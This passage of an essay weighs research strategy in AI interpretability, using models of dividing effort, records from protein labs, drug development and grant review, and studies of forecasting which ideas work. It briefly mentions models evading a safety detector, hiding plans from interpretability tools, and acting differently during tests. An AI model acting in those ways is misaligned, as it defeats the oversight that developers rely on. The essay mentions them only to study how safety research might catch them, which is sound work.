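That comparison somewhat favors the newer work, because the team trained new models to be easy to interpret and didn't have to explain an existing one. Gao says this approach can't itself scale to frontier models. The hope is that researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018.

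Gao's measures may have the same weakness as the scores for autoencoders. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones, and nobody knows how much a better score on a weak test is worth. The DeepMind team would judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the ambitious goal makes sense, arguing that no person can hold all the detail of a large network in mind. Even someone with plenty of time to answer a single question about the network would need to show that nothing elsewhere in it invalidated the answer. If a rough answer is enough, the commenter found it unclear how the goal differs from the pragmatic one. The commenter objected more to the stated goal than to the work, and wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue because they seemed more likely to apply to very different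 future systems.

Another commenter gave an argument for ambitious work that may be better than either of Gao's. If developers use a detector to decide which models to keep, they will tend to keep models that evade it. With a fuller understanding, they could correct the cause of a problem instead of selecting against its symptoms, and this might be harder to evade. Nobody has yet understood a large model well enough to test this.

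### Steinhardt's alternative

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Steinhardt (2025) thinks the pragmatic side is right to base its work on behaviour and data but pays too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. The ambitious side takes that structure seriously, but its approach seems to him very indirect and possibly hopeless. He proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting.

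Researchers would first choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it learns something about another model's internals, such as predicting the effect of disabling certain neurons. They would then train the assistant on a large amount of data and find a way to extract what it has learned.

His group's example is the predictive concept decoder. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. The researchers train both parts on many activations and outputs from web text, then train the system to answer people's questions.

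This approach has a measurable goal and should improve with more data and computing power. But it relies on the assistant to understand the network, and Steinhardt only presumes that a large enough assistant would do so completely. The assistant could also predict correctly for the wrong reasons. It helps that people can inspect the list of concepts, but the decoder may fill gaps with plausible guesses. He suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test. His group has used the system on several concrete tasks, but the post doesn't compare the results with what the same effort would have achieved using either of the other approaches.

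### Can anyone justify a breakthrough in advance?

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made the best-known objection to the pragmatic position in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories. Ngo thinks they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

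He is probably right that nobody could have predicted those effects. Darwin spent about twenty years on natural selection before he published *On the Origin of Species*, so a strict ten-year limit would have ruled it out. But famous successes can't show how often curiosity leads to a breakthrough. If a thousand people each follow their curiosity for twenty years, there might be two breakthroughs or fifty, and Newton and Darwin would look equally impressive either way. The DeepMind team says the hard part is working out which ideas are great, not persevering with them.

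Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a similar argument using Galileo. In 1609 Galileo heard about the spyglass, built his own, and soon raised its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found the moons of Jupiter.

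A reader named Davi objected that this wasn't idle curiosity, because Galileo hoped to help answer the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added more about Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Galileo already had a working instrument and a question it might help to answer, and looking took little extra effort. With that correction, the example is a good argument for trying existing tools on new questions, which the DeepMind team also recommends. It is much less relevant to whether to spend years on a theory with no results along the way.

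The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights. Its members agree that some of the field should do it, but disagree about how much. They expect the field to do too much of it relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most. They also say that a two-week limit needn't stop anyone from working on a hard problem. The limit can be a date to check in, and a researcher whose approach has failed can try another on the same problem. Darwin could have passed such checks for twenty years, since the team lets people continue as long as they keep having ideas.

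Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo then said he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people predict whether a safety method will work. He considers interpretability one of only about two areas of AI safety that seem reliably good. But he worries that pragmatic interpretability could drift from its purpose. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently during tests might end up producing evidence to persuade politicians instead of making models safer.

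Shah accepts that incremental safety work can backfire but thinks it substantially reduces risk on average, while Ngo is unsure whether much of it helps. That disagreement can't be settled by looking at the history of physics and biology. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI, and so helped create the risks these researchers are trying to reduce.

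### Do baselines select against understanding?

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh also criticizes the team's insistence on comparing new methods with simple ones. Yogesh argues that researchers who study a model's internals take on a lot of extra work and then have to compete with methods that need none of it. The projects that survive will be those that beat the baseline, even if others taught people more about the model. Understanding and practical performance are separate achievements, and Yogesh expects that people will soon count only practical performance, which can be scored.

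The DeepMind team partly answers this by applying different standards to two kinds of contribution. It considers comparison with baselines crucial for a project that offers a better method, but judges an insight into a model mainly by whether it leads to a successful prediction. For example, in the project that used a reasoning model to determine when a base model should backtrack, the team didn't think it very important to compare the researchers' method for finding differences between the models with other methods.

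But the team also thinks that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are about methods, because most facts about today's models won't be directly useful later. Most projects would therefore still have to beat a baseline. Yogesh's criticism applies to those projects, because losing to a baseline early on can wrongly suggest that a method doesn't work.

Giving up baselines would be worse. A weak baseline made autoencoder probes look better than ordinary ones on Anthropic's biology task, and without a fairer comparison researchers might have spent another year on them. It is more sensible to keep the comparison but not abandon a line of research after one loss. Wins also call for some caution. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the pragmatic shift but warns that Goodhart's law is a risk throughout.

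Yogesh's main example is Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Anthropic concedes that researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include things that aren't there. Yogesh concludes that the method could fail both as an explanation and as a safety tool. His judgment of it as a safety tool seems too harsh, since an unreliable description can still suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test. But Steinhardt's assistants could make the same kind of mistake.

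### Dividing people between two lines

Almost everyone in this dispute wants some people on each side, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a field has two lines of research that could solve the same problem. Line A has a 60% chance of being sound and line B a 30% chance. If a line is sound, each person working on it has an independent 50% chance of making it succeed. With *n* people, the chances of success are

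A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)  and  B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

If the lines are independent, four people could divide up as follows:

| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one line succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 56% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 57% |
| 1 | 3 | 48% |
| 0 | 4 | 28% |

Line B should still get one person, even though it is only half as likely to be sound. A fourth person on line A would add less than 4 percentage points, because the first three would probably find whatever there is to find. The same person on line B would add about 7. Weitzman's rule determines which line a single searcher should try first, not how many people should work on each at once.

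A bigger field should spread its effort more widely. With two people, both should work on A. With ten, the best division is six and four, which gives a 71% chance of success, compared with 60% if all ten work on A.

In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled how researchers choose between rival theories. He was interested in how a community can do better when some of its members work on a theory that looks less likely, which won't happen if every scientist picks the most promising one. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science's practice of crediting whoever makes a discovery first can lead to an efficient division of effort.

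In the example, suppose the first person to succeed on a line gets all the credit, and everyone on that line is equally likely to be first. The fourth person has a 14% chance of getting the credit on line A and a 15% chance on line B, so she chooses B. None of the other three would gain by following her. If everyone on a successful line got full credit, her chances would be 56% on A and 15% on B, and nobody would work on B.

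People also choose research they enjoy, as the DeepMind team says, and this could put too many of them on either line. Advice to the next researcher therefore depends on how many people work on each line. Suppose the best split of four researchers is three on A and one on B. One person should move from B to A if two work on each, but from A to B if all four work on A. Two people who agree about the merits of the lines could still give opposite advice if they disagree about how many researchers are on each.

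Nobody seems to have a good count of how many researchers work on each approach. The DeepMind team's advice might be right, but its central claim about oversupply is an impression. The team says it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded, although it believes that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven basic science. The categories are also loose. For example, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists the philosopher David Chalmers alongside Nanda under pragmatic interpretability.

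### How far from existing knowledge to aim

Researchers also have to decide how far beyond current knowledge to aim. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) models this choice by placing all possible questions along a line. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so each discovery helps people guess the answers to questions near it. Guesses become less reliable farther from what is known, and once their variance exceeds a threshold *q*, people are better off not using them.

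A discovery at a distance *d* beyond the edge of knowledge is worth

*V*(*d*) = *d* − *d*²/(6*q*), for distances up to 4*q*

The first term grows because a more distant discovery covers more questions. The second reflects how much less reliable guesses become about the questions in between. A discovery at distance *q* is worth 0.83*q*, one at 3*q* is worth the maximum of 1.5*q*, and one at 6*q* is worth only 1.15*q* because guesses about much of the gap are too uncertain to be useful.

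Distant questions are also harder to answer. Researchers who must put in the effort themselves and are rewarded only for the immediate value of their work therefore choose questions at a distance between 2*q* and 3*q*, which is closer than would be best for everyone else.

A discovery beyond 3*q*, which Carnehl and Schneider call a moonshot, can still be worthwhile because it helps the next researcher. After a discovery at 6*q*, she can aim for the middle of the gap, and if she succeeds, the two discoveries are worth 3*q* together. In one of their examples, a first discovery at 3*q* leads the next researcher to go only another 2.1*q*, for a total value of 2.87*q*. She is also more likely to succeed after the moonshot, because she knows the answers on both sides of her question.

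Moonshots are worthwhile only if the funder is patient and research is neither very easy nor very hard. If research takes no effort, researchers already take the best steps without help. If it takes too much, whoever comes next will probably fail to fill the gap the moonshot leaves. Aiming extremely far away, at a so-called "marsshot", doesn't help either, because the discovery is too remote to guide anyone.

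Gao's goal of an interpretable GPT-1 is well beyond what researchers can do now, but achieving it would give others something to build on. Trying to understand a whole frontier model straight away seems even further out of reach.

But the model can't show that Gao's project is worth funding. In its main version, the funder controls the first researcher's choices at no cost and can ensure that the moonshot succeeds, which is what the pragmatic side doubts. Carnehl and Schneider report that their result holds in numerical tests that include the costs. However, interpretability researchers don't know those costs, and a funder who expects AGI within a few years can't be very patient.

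The model does support having different incentives in different places. Carnehl and Schneider cite a study of structural biology by Hill and Stein, who found that research consortia made more novel discoveries than university researchers, but that these discoveries had less immediate value. By the same reasoning, interpretability may benefit from having DeepMind and OpenAI researchers pursue different aims, as one of Gao's commenters suggested, as long as both keep publishing.

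### Probabilities, goals and deadlines

Some of this dispute is about facts that people could eventually check, such as whether full understanding is possible. Gao admits that it might not be. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford describes and disputes a stronger doubt, that as systems grow, faithful explanations become too complex for people to use. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools and leaves open only whether they will do it before superintelligent models are in wide use. The company's business depends on interpretability working, so its confidence is weak evidence. Scores above zero on Gao's strictest tests, first with small models and then with larger ones, would be much better evidence.

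Another factual question is how similar dangerous AI will be to current models. The DeepMind team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will look fairly similar to today's. Gao expects large differences, which would make general knowledge more valuable and tests on today's models less informative.

They also disagree about how much a partial understanding is worth. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda said he used to think interpretability had a low chance of an enormous benefit, but now sees a high chance of a moderate one. He thinks that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help a good deal if developers combined it with other safety methods. That is reasonable for catching ordinary mistakes, but less reassuring if a model could hide its plans in whatever the researchers missed.

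Bau and the DeepMind team have different goals, and better evidence won't settle that disagreement. Bau could accept all of the team's probabilities and still choose different projects. He divides interpretability's aims into catching deceptive models, helping people understand more about the world, and answering scientific questions about what thinking is. He considers helping people understand the world the most important aim and thinks too few people work on it. The DeepMind team's priority is for AGI to go well. The team says that someone who mainly wants scientific understanding has less use for its North Stars but should still test their insights with objective tasks.

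Deadlines can matter as much as either. Suppose line A is now pragmatic work and line B is ambitious work, with the same chances of success as before. The two no longer solve the same problem, so their values add up, and a success on B is worth three times as much as one on A but may come too late to be useful. The best division of four people then depends on the chance that B's result would arrive in time:

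| Chance that B's result arrives in time | People on A | People on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 33% | 2 | 2 |
| 8% to 33% | 3 | 1 |
| Below 8% | 4 | 0 |

The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon. One of Gao's defenders in the comments would call an ambitious project promising if ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, could produce useful results. The team and the commenter could agree on the project's chance of success in ten years and still disagree about whether anyone should start it. If AI could do those ten years of work in two, the project would become a better choice even for someone who expects AGI soon.

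## Records from other laboratories and research programmes

Interpretability teams mostly describe the projects that worked, so much of the dispute over how to divide the field's effort is based on impressions. Some other fields have records that include failures. The most detailed are from structural biology, where a US funding programme required laboratories to log every experiment they ran.

### Four laboratories and a million trials

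Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and drug designers often need to know the shape of the protein they target. Between 2000 and 2015, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.3 billion on laboratories that worked out these shapes in bulk. In *Exploit or Explore?* (2022), the economist Ran Zhuo used their logs to study how the four largest labs chose what to work on.

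Each protein was a separate project. In each trial, a lab tried to clone the protein's gene, make cells produce the protein, purify it, prepare it for study and determine its structure. A failure at any stage ended the trial, and the next one had to start from the beginning. The logs cover 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins, and about 98% of the trials failed. Labs tried 71% of the proteins only once and fewer than 4% more than ten times.

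A large lab started about 35 trials a day on average and could choose among tens of thousands of proteins. It could return to a protein that looked promising (exploit) or try one it knew little about (explore). The labs used machine learning to predict each trial's chance of success from the protein's properties and past results, so they could learn about one protein from trials on similar ones.

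#### Inferring the value of exploration

Zhuo inferred how much the labs valued exploration from the trials they chose. The first step was to rebuild the labs' predictions for each date from 2005 onwards, using only the results available by then. The model then assumes that a lab gave every possible trial a score and ran those with the highest:

score = expected payoff + √(*a*/*j*) + *bt*

The expected payoff is the predicted chance of success multiplied by the value of the structure, which depends on qualities the NIH rewarded, such as novelty and medical importance. The second term is an exploration bonus, where *j* is the trial number for a protein, starting at 1. The fourth trial gets half the bonus of the first, and the hundredth gets a tenth. In the last term, *t* is the time since the lab last worked on the protein. The model also includes random variation in the labs' choices.

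If a lab keeps giving first trials to proteins with lower expected payoffs than others it has already tried, only a large value of *a* can account for this in the model. Zhuo estimated *a*, *b* and the weights on each quality by finding the values that made the labs' real choices most likely. A lab that ignored exploration would have an *a* of zero, but the estimates were clearly above zero at all four labs. The estimates of *b* were negative, which means the labs tended to leave old projects alone, perhaps because the people who knew about them had moved on.

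After the NIH began to put more weight on medical importance in 2009, the model's estimate of that weight at the Northeast lab rose from 21.5 to 52.9, which supports the model. Simulated labs that followed the fitted rule also published about as many structures as the real ones. Zhuo reports that all the simulated results were within 10% of the real ones, but the simulated Midwest lab had 2,524 citations, 20% fewer than the real lab's 3,145.

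#### The simulation without exploration

Zhuo then removed the exploration bonus and ran the simulation again from 2005:

| Laboratory | Proteins attempted | Structures published | Citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northeast | −79% | −64% | −65% |
| Midwest | −81% | −67% | −66% |
| New York | −91% | −61% | −60% |
| Joint Center, California | −74% | −17% | −15% |
| All four | −82% | −51% | −57% |

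The Northeast lab's output stayed as high as before in the first simulated year. It then declined steadily because the lab used up the proteins that already looked promising and hadn't looked for others.

In the New York lab's records, more than half of the successful trials have missing dates or dates in an impossible order. Leaving that lab out makes little difference, since structures still fall by 49% and citations by 55%.

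The size of the fall depends more on how Zhuo defined a lab that doesn't explore. The simulation set both *a* and *b* to zero, which also removed the labs' tendency to leave old projects alone, and it kept the weights from the model with exploration. When Zhuo instead fitted a model without exploration to the Northeast lab's choices, the simulated lab published 597 structures rather than 394, which is 46% below the full model's 1,097 rather than 64%. The simulation also had to use a statistical model to predict the results of trials that never took place, although that model was trained on the whole record.

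A lab that never explores is an extreme comparison, so beating it doesn't mean the real labs explored the right amount. Zhuo (2025) tested several other rules in a revised version of the study, *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*. One was to try every protein once and then always choose the trial with the highest expected payoff. This would have raised one lab's total reward by up to 28%, but at some other labs no rule tested did better than the one the lab already seemed to follow. Without the initial round of trials, this rule did worse at every lab. With only four labs, Zhuo could not fully explain why the best rule varied.

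The revised study also estimates that the labs' rewards would have nearly doubled if they had known every protein's true chance of success. That gain is Howard's value of perfect information, estimated for a real research programme, and it suggests that better predictions can be worth a lot even to groups that already explore.

#### How far interpretability resembles protein work

A second structure of the same protein had very little value, so a lab had to keep finding new proteins, which made exploration especially valuable. An interpretability team can reuse a successful method on other models and questions, so it would probably lose less than 51% of its output if it stopped exploring, though it would still lose some as models change.

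The labs also had the resources to try almost everything once. Their trials followed standard procedures, and NIH officials told Zhuo that nobody recorded the cost of each trial or systematically considered cost differences when choosing. The study therefore can't test rules that divide a project's chance of success by its cost. Those rules matter a great deal when one candidate takes an afternoon and another takes three months. A small interpretability team could copy the labs' first round only by running pilots that take a few hours.

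Success was also easy to recognise, because a lab either determined a structure or didn't. Even so, the record provides little evidence about most of the proteins that labs dropped. If each trial on a protein has a 5% chance of success, ten trials will produce a structure about 40% of the time. Zhuo could estimate what the labs missed only because the labs had run so many trials on similar proteins. Interpretability lacks both the agreed measure of success and the many comparable attempts that such an estimate would need.

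### Early stopping at a drug company

Pharmaceutical companies have a strong reason to stop bad projects early, because the final trials in patients are usually the most expensive. AstraZeneca reviewed its small-molecule drug projects from 2005 to 2010 to find out what separated the successes from the failures. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes the resulting "5R" framework, used to judge whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential.

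AstraZeneca introduced the 5R framework in 2011. The share of the company's candidate drugs that completed Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018). Phase III is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval.

The framework may not account for all of this large improvement. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that AstraZeneca had previously brought more drugs into late-stage development than the industry average, and that they had failed at a higher rate. A company that starts from an unusually bad period is likely to improve somewhat whatever it does. The later results also covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, which may have been easier to develop.

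AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets, tested safety and selected patients at the same time as it stopped weak projects, and any of these changes could have made the surviving drugs better. Drugs often take more than five years to get through all these stages, so the company had probably chosen many of the drugs in the later figure before 2011. There was no comparison group of similar projects run without the framework.

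A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more successful drugs. Suppose a company used to take 100 candidates forward and 4 succeeded. If it now takes only 16 forward and 3 succeed, its success rate has risen from 4% to 19%, but it has one drug fewer. This could still be a good trade, since the company avoids the cost of developing 84 candidates. To find out, it would need to compare that cost with what the lost drug would have been worth.

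An interpretability team that stops projects early faces the same problem if it judges itself by the success rate of the projects it continues. It also has less to gain than a drug company from stopping just before the end, because interpretability projects rarely have a final stage as expensive as Phase III. Stopping saves more when the next step is something like training a full set of autoencoders for a frontier model.

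AstraZeneca's review of its failures is easier to copy than its success rate. An interpretability team could go through its last twenty projects, record why each one stopped, and look for causes that a short check would have caught. But much of interpretability is more like new areas of biology, which BioCentury considers a better test of the framework than well-established drug targets, so a checklist based on old failures may not include the reason the next project fails.

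### Do expert reviewers pick the best proposals?

A panel of scientists scores each application for an NIH research grant. The NIH converts the score into a percentile, where lower is better, and generally funds the best-ranked applications first. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 found that grants with better scores tended to produce more publications and citations. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, grants ranked about 10 percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations.

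Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in this dataset that had scored 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. In pairs with one grant above the median for citations and one below, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, barely more than chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

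The two analyses are compatible. Fang and colleagues also found that each percentile point was worth about 9.6 citations on average. By that estimate, funding the better-scored half of these grants instead of a random half would have added roughly 45 citations per grant, compared with an average of 291 per grant in the full dataset. An agency that funds thousands of grants should care about a gain of that size. But citations vary so much between grants that the scores are almost useless for choosing between two good applications.

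Both estimates have flaws. Fang and colleagues could not adjust citations for the year of the award, and newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations, which could make the scores look more predictive than they were. But any measure looks less predictive within a narrow range of good scores than across all applications.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery or by the agency's priorities. An interpretability team could do something similar. Colleagues can probably help it discard weak ideas, but once several good ones remain, a long discussion of which is best may not be worth the time. The team could start with the one that takes the least work to test.

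How a team combines its reviewers' opinions also affects what it chooses. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that funding agencies typically average reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to score consistently high. A proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 has a lower average than one with three 7s. If the 2 reflects a risk that the project might fail completely, a team that can stop early should give it less weight, because the worst outcomes of a line of research don't affect its reserve value. But if the third reviewer has found a fatal flaw, the team should listen to them.

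Both analyses include only grants that the NIH funded, so they can't show how many excellent applications it rejected. In the larger analysis, about 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out. Among these grants, worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff seem to have had good reasons for these exceptions. That is some support for reconsidering rejected ideas, although it doesn't mean that the typical rejected application was any good.

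Citations are also a worse measure of success for a team that wants to make AI safer than for a funder of basic biology, because many researchers can cite a method that nobody manages to use. Reviewers who score a grant have to predict how years of work by a whole laboratory will turn out, whereas an interpretability researcher may only need to predict the result of next week's experiment.

### Continuing because of past work

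The protein records also offer some evidence on whether sunk costs influence labs' choices. If sunk costs mattered, a protein with many past trials would be more likely to get another trial than a protein with few, even when both had the same expected payoff.

Zhuo's main model can't detect a sunk-cost effect, because the bonus it gives a protein can only shrink as the number of trials grows. But the revised study also fitted a more flexible model in which past trials could either raise or lower a protein's priority. Past trials lowered it, though each additional trial had a smaller effect. On average, the labs favoured proteins they had tried less often, the opposite of what a strong sunk-cost effect would produce.

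That average mostly reflects the many proteins that labs tried once or twice, but labs tried a few far more often. The most-tried protein had 93 trials at the Northeast lab, 802 at the Joint Center and 1,465 at the Midwest lab. The number of trials alone can't show whether the labs kept trying for too long or whether these proteins were so important that even a tiny chance of success justified another attempt.

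The labs could also move on more easily because failed trials were routine, another protein was always available, and the NIH had assigned many of the proteins. An interpretability researcher may have spent six months on their own idea, with a paper and their reputation depending on it, so they probably feel much more pressure to continue.

AstraZeneca's earlier record is just as ambiguous. Its high rate of late failures could mean that managers were reluctant to stop projects they had already spent a lot of money on, or that their early tests were too poor to identify the bad ones. To tell which, a company would need to know how likely its managers thought each drug was to succeed when they decided to continue. At the end of each time-box, before discussing whether to continue, an interpretability team can write down its estimates of the chance of success and the work remaining. If it repeatedly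 continues old projects with estimates that would be too low to start a new one, past work is probably affecting its decisions.

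## Experiments on predicting which ideas will work

Written estimates of each project's chance of success help a team rank its projects only if they are better than guesses. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well researchers and language models predict which ideas will work. Nearly all the tests use ideas from machine learning, where a benchmark score shows which idea did better.

### Experts judging published ideas

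*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model. A forecaster reads a description of each idea without the results, then predicts which one won on more of the paper's benchmarks.

The human forecasters were 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. They spent about nine minutes on each pair of ideas. Wen and colleagues had a version of GPT-4.1 judge the same 45 pairs. They had fine-tuned it on 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it summaries of related papers.

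| Forecaster | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with related papers | 29 | 64.4% |

With 45 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 64%. The model's lead over the majority vote is also uncertain, because it is only seven pairs. If the two made their errors independently, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

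The 60% for the best experts is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because Wen and colleagues chose the best expert on each topic using the same pairs they then scored. Choosing this way inflates the score, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

The experts didn't agree with each other much either. Each sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people voting by coin toss would each do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

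#### What the choice of pairs does to the result

Both ideas in each pair were good enough to appear in a paper, if only as a baseline. Most ideas that a team considers would never get that far, and it may be easier to spot a hopeless idea than to rank two decent ones. NIH reviewers' scores were also poor at separating good applications from one another. The experts might therefore still be useful for screening a long list of ideas.

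In other ways, published pairs may be too easy. People who already knew the results wrote the papers, and a language model wrote the descriptions from the full papers. The model was told to leave out the results, but its description of the winning method may still be more careful. Papers also rarely propose a method that loses to its baselines, so a forecaster could do well by recognising which idea is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues found that their model's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, which is some evidence that it didn't rely on this shortcut.

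The model got 77% right on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, with a margin of error of about 2 points. To rule out clues from publication, Wen and colleagues also tested it on unpublished ideas, each paired with its baseline. It got 21 of 33 right (63.6%), with a margin of error of about 16 points. This second score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the ideas beat their baselines, because a forecaster could score well by always giving the more common answer.

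### Ratings before and after the work

The unpublished ideas came from an experiment in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). Human experts had written 19 of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. All were new ways of prompting language models. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, let them name topics they knew, and randomly assigned each researcher an idea from those topics without revealing who had written it.

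The researchers spent 103 hours on average carrying out an idea and writing a short paper about it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Reviewers who didn't know the source of the idea then scored the finished work from 1 to 10. An earlier group of reviewers had scored the ideas alone.

| | Before the work | After the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
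| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas at first but lower at the end. The final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' ratings clearly fell more than the human ideas' ratings did. A team that had used the first ratings to choose between the two sources would have chosen the AI ideas and gained nothing.

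The ratings were no better at ranking ideas from the same source. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The correlation between excitement scores for AI ideas was −0.32. With so few ideas, only a correlation above about 0.4 could be distinguished from chance, so the ratings could have modest predictive value that this experiment was too small to detect.

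The reviewers' comments suggest one reason for the poor forecasts. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and rated how interesting that success would be. Afterwards, they paid much more attention to the results, the baselines and the design of the experiments. An interpretability team could avoid some of this by asking colleagues separately how likely the idea is to beat a named baseline and how much it would matter if it did.

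Six of the AI ideas also lost an attractive feature when the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the proposed studies with human participants, to save time and money. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out.

### Training models on past results

Models forecast much better when they learn from the results of earlier comparisons. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public NLP leaderboards and trained small 8-billion-parameter models on most of them. The best model got 77.1% of 869 test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no training on the task.

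These scores are better than they look. Language models often pick whichever idea comes first, so both groups asked every question twice, once with the ideas in each order, and counted a model as right only if it gave the correct answer both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. Wen and colleagues describe untrained models that scored around 50% as no better than guessing, which is too harsh under this scoring rule. If such a model gave consistent answers for 80% of the pairs, for example, it was right about more than 60% of those.

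Mule and colleagues also found that the small model was right 71% of the time when the two results in a pair were close and about 85% of the time when they were further apart. Mistakes on close pairs matter less for choosing projects, because picking the worse of two nearly equal ideas does little harm.

The skill didn't transfer well to other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the best small model scored 49%, barely ahead of GPT-5's 46%. These pairs were also more recent, which may explain part of the drop. In the main test, the training data included ideas as recent as the ones the model had to judge, an advantage that a real forecaster never has.

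The best small model scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned version had reached 77%. They also trained some models to explain their choices. One of these models began giving superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

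### Forecasting new experiments

Later studies have tested models on new experiments instead of published ones. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a report on the data and asked which of two programs would perform better. The models were right for 61.5% of 18,438 pairs.

Stronger models predict results better, at least on small problems. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose and carry out changes to solutions for eight competition tasks, then asked five models to forecast the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 ideas, and its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49). But *R*² ranged from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39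 on identifying dog breeds, and nobody could have known in advance which tasks it would forecast well. Half the ideas were meant to seem plausible but lower the score, so the mix was unlike a normal list of candidates.

Bansal and colleagues found that every model underestimates large changes, as even a good forecaster should when it lacks full information. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with Opus 5.5's *R*² of 0.49 would predict changes that rise by 0.49 for every 1 in the actual change. Opus 5.5's predictions rose by 0.61, so they were too large for their accuracy. Dividing 0.49 by 0.61 gives 0.8, so a team should shrink Opus 5.5's forecasts by about a fifth. For Kimi K3, the least accurate model, the same calculation suggests shrinking its forecasts by almost two-fifths.

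#### Records of past experiments

A team can also improve a model's forecasts without training it, by showing it the results of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,653 experiments in training and running language models. They measured how well Claude Opus 5 ranked experiments it hadn't seen, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when it was given records of earlier experiments from the same project.

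In one project, records of 34 past experiments were enough to raise the prediction score from 0.48 to 0.62, and a busy interpretability team could collect that many in a few months. In another, all 13 models improved when given such records, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Longer reasoning helped much less.

Records from other projects also helped, but they can mislead. One proposed change was a variant of an optimizer called Muon, which had usually improved results elsewhere. A simple statistical method predicted a gain because it averaged the most similar past results. But this project already used Muon, and the variant made its results worse. The language model had predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

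### Knowing when a forecast is reliable

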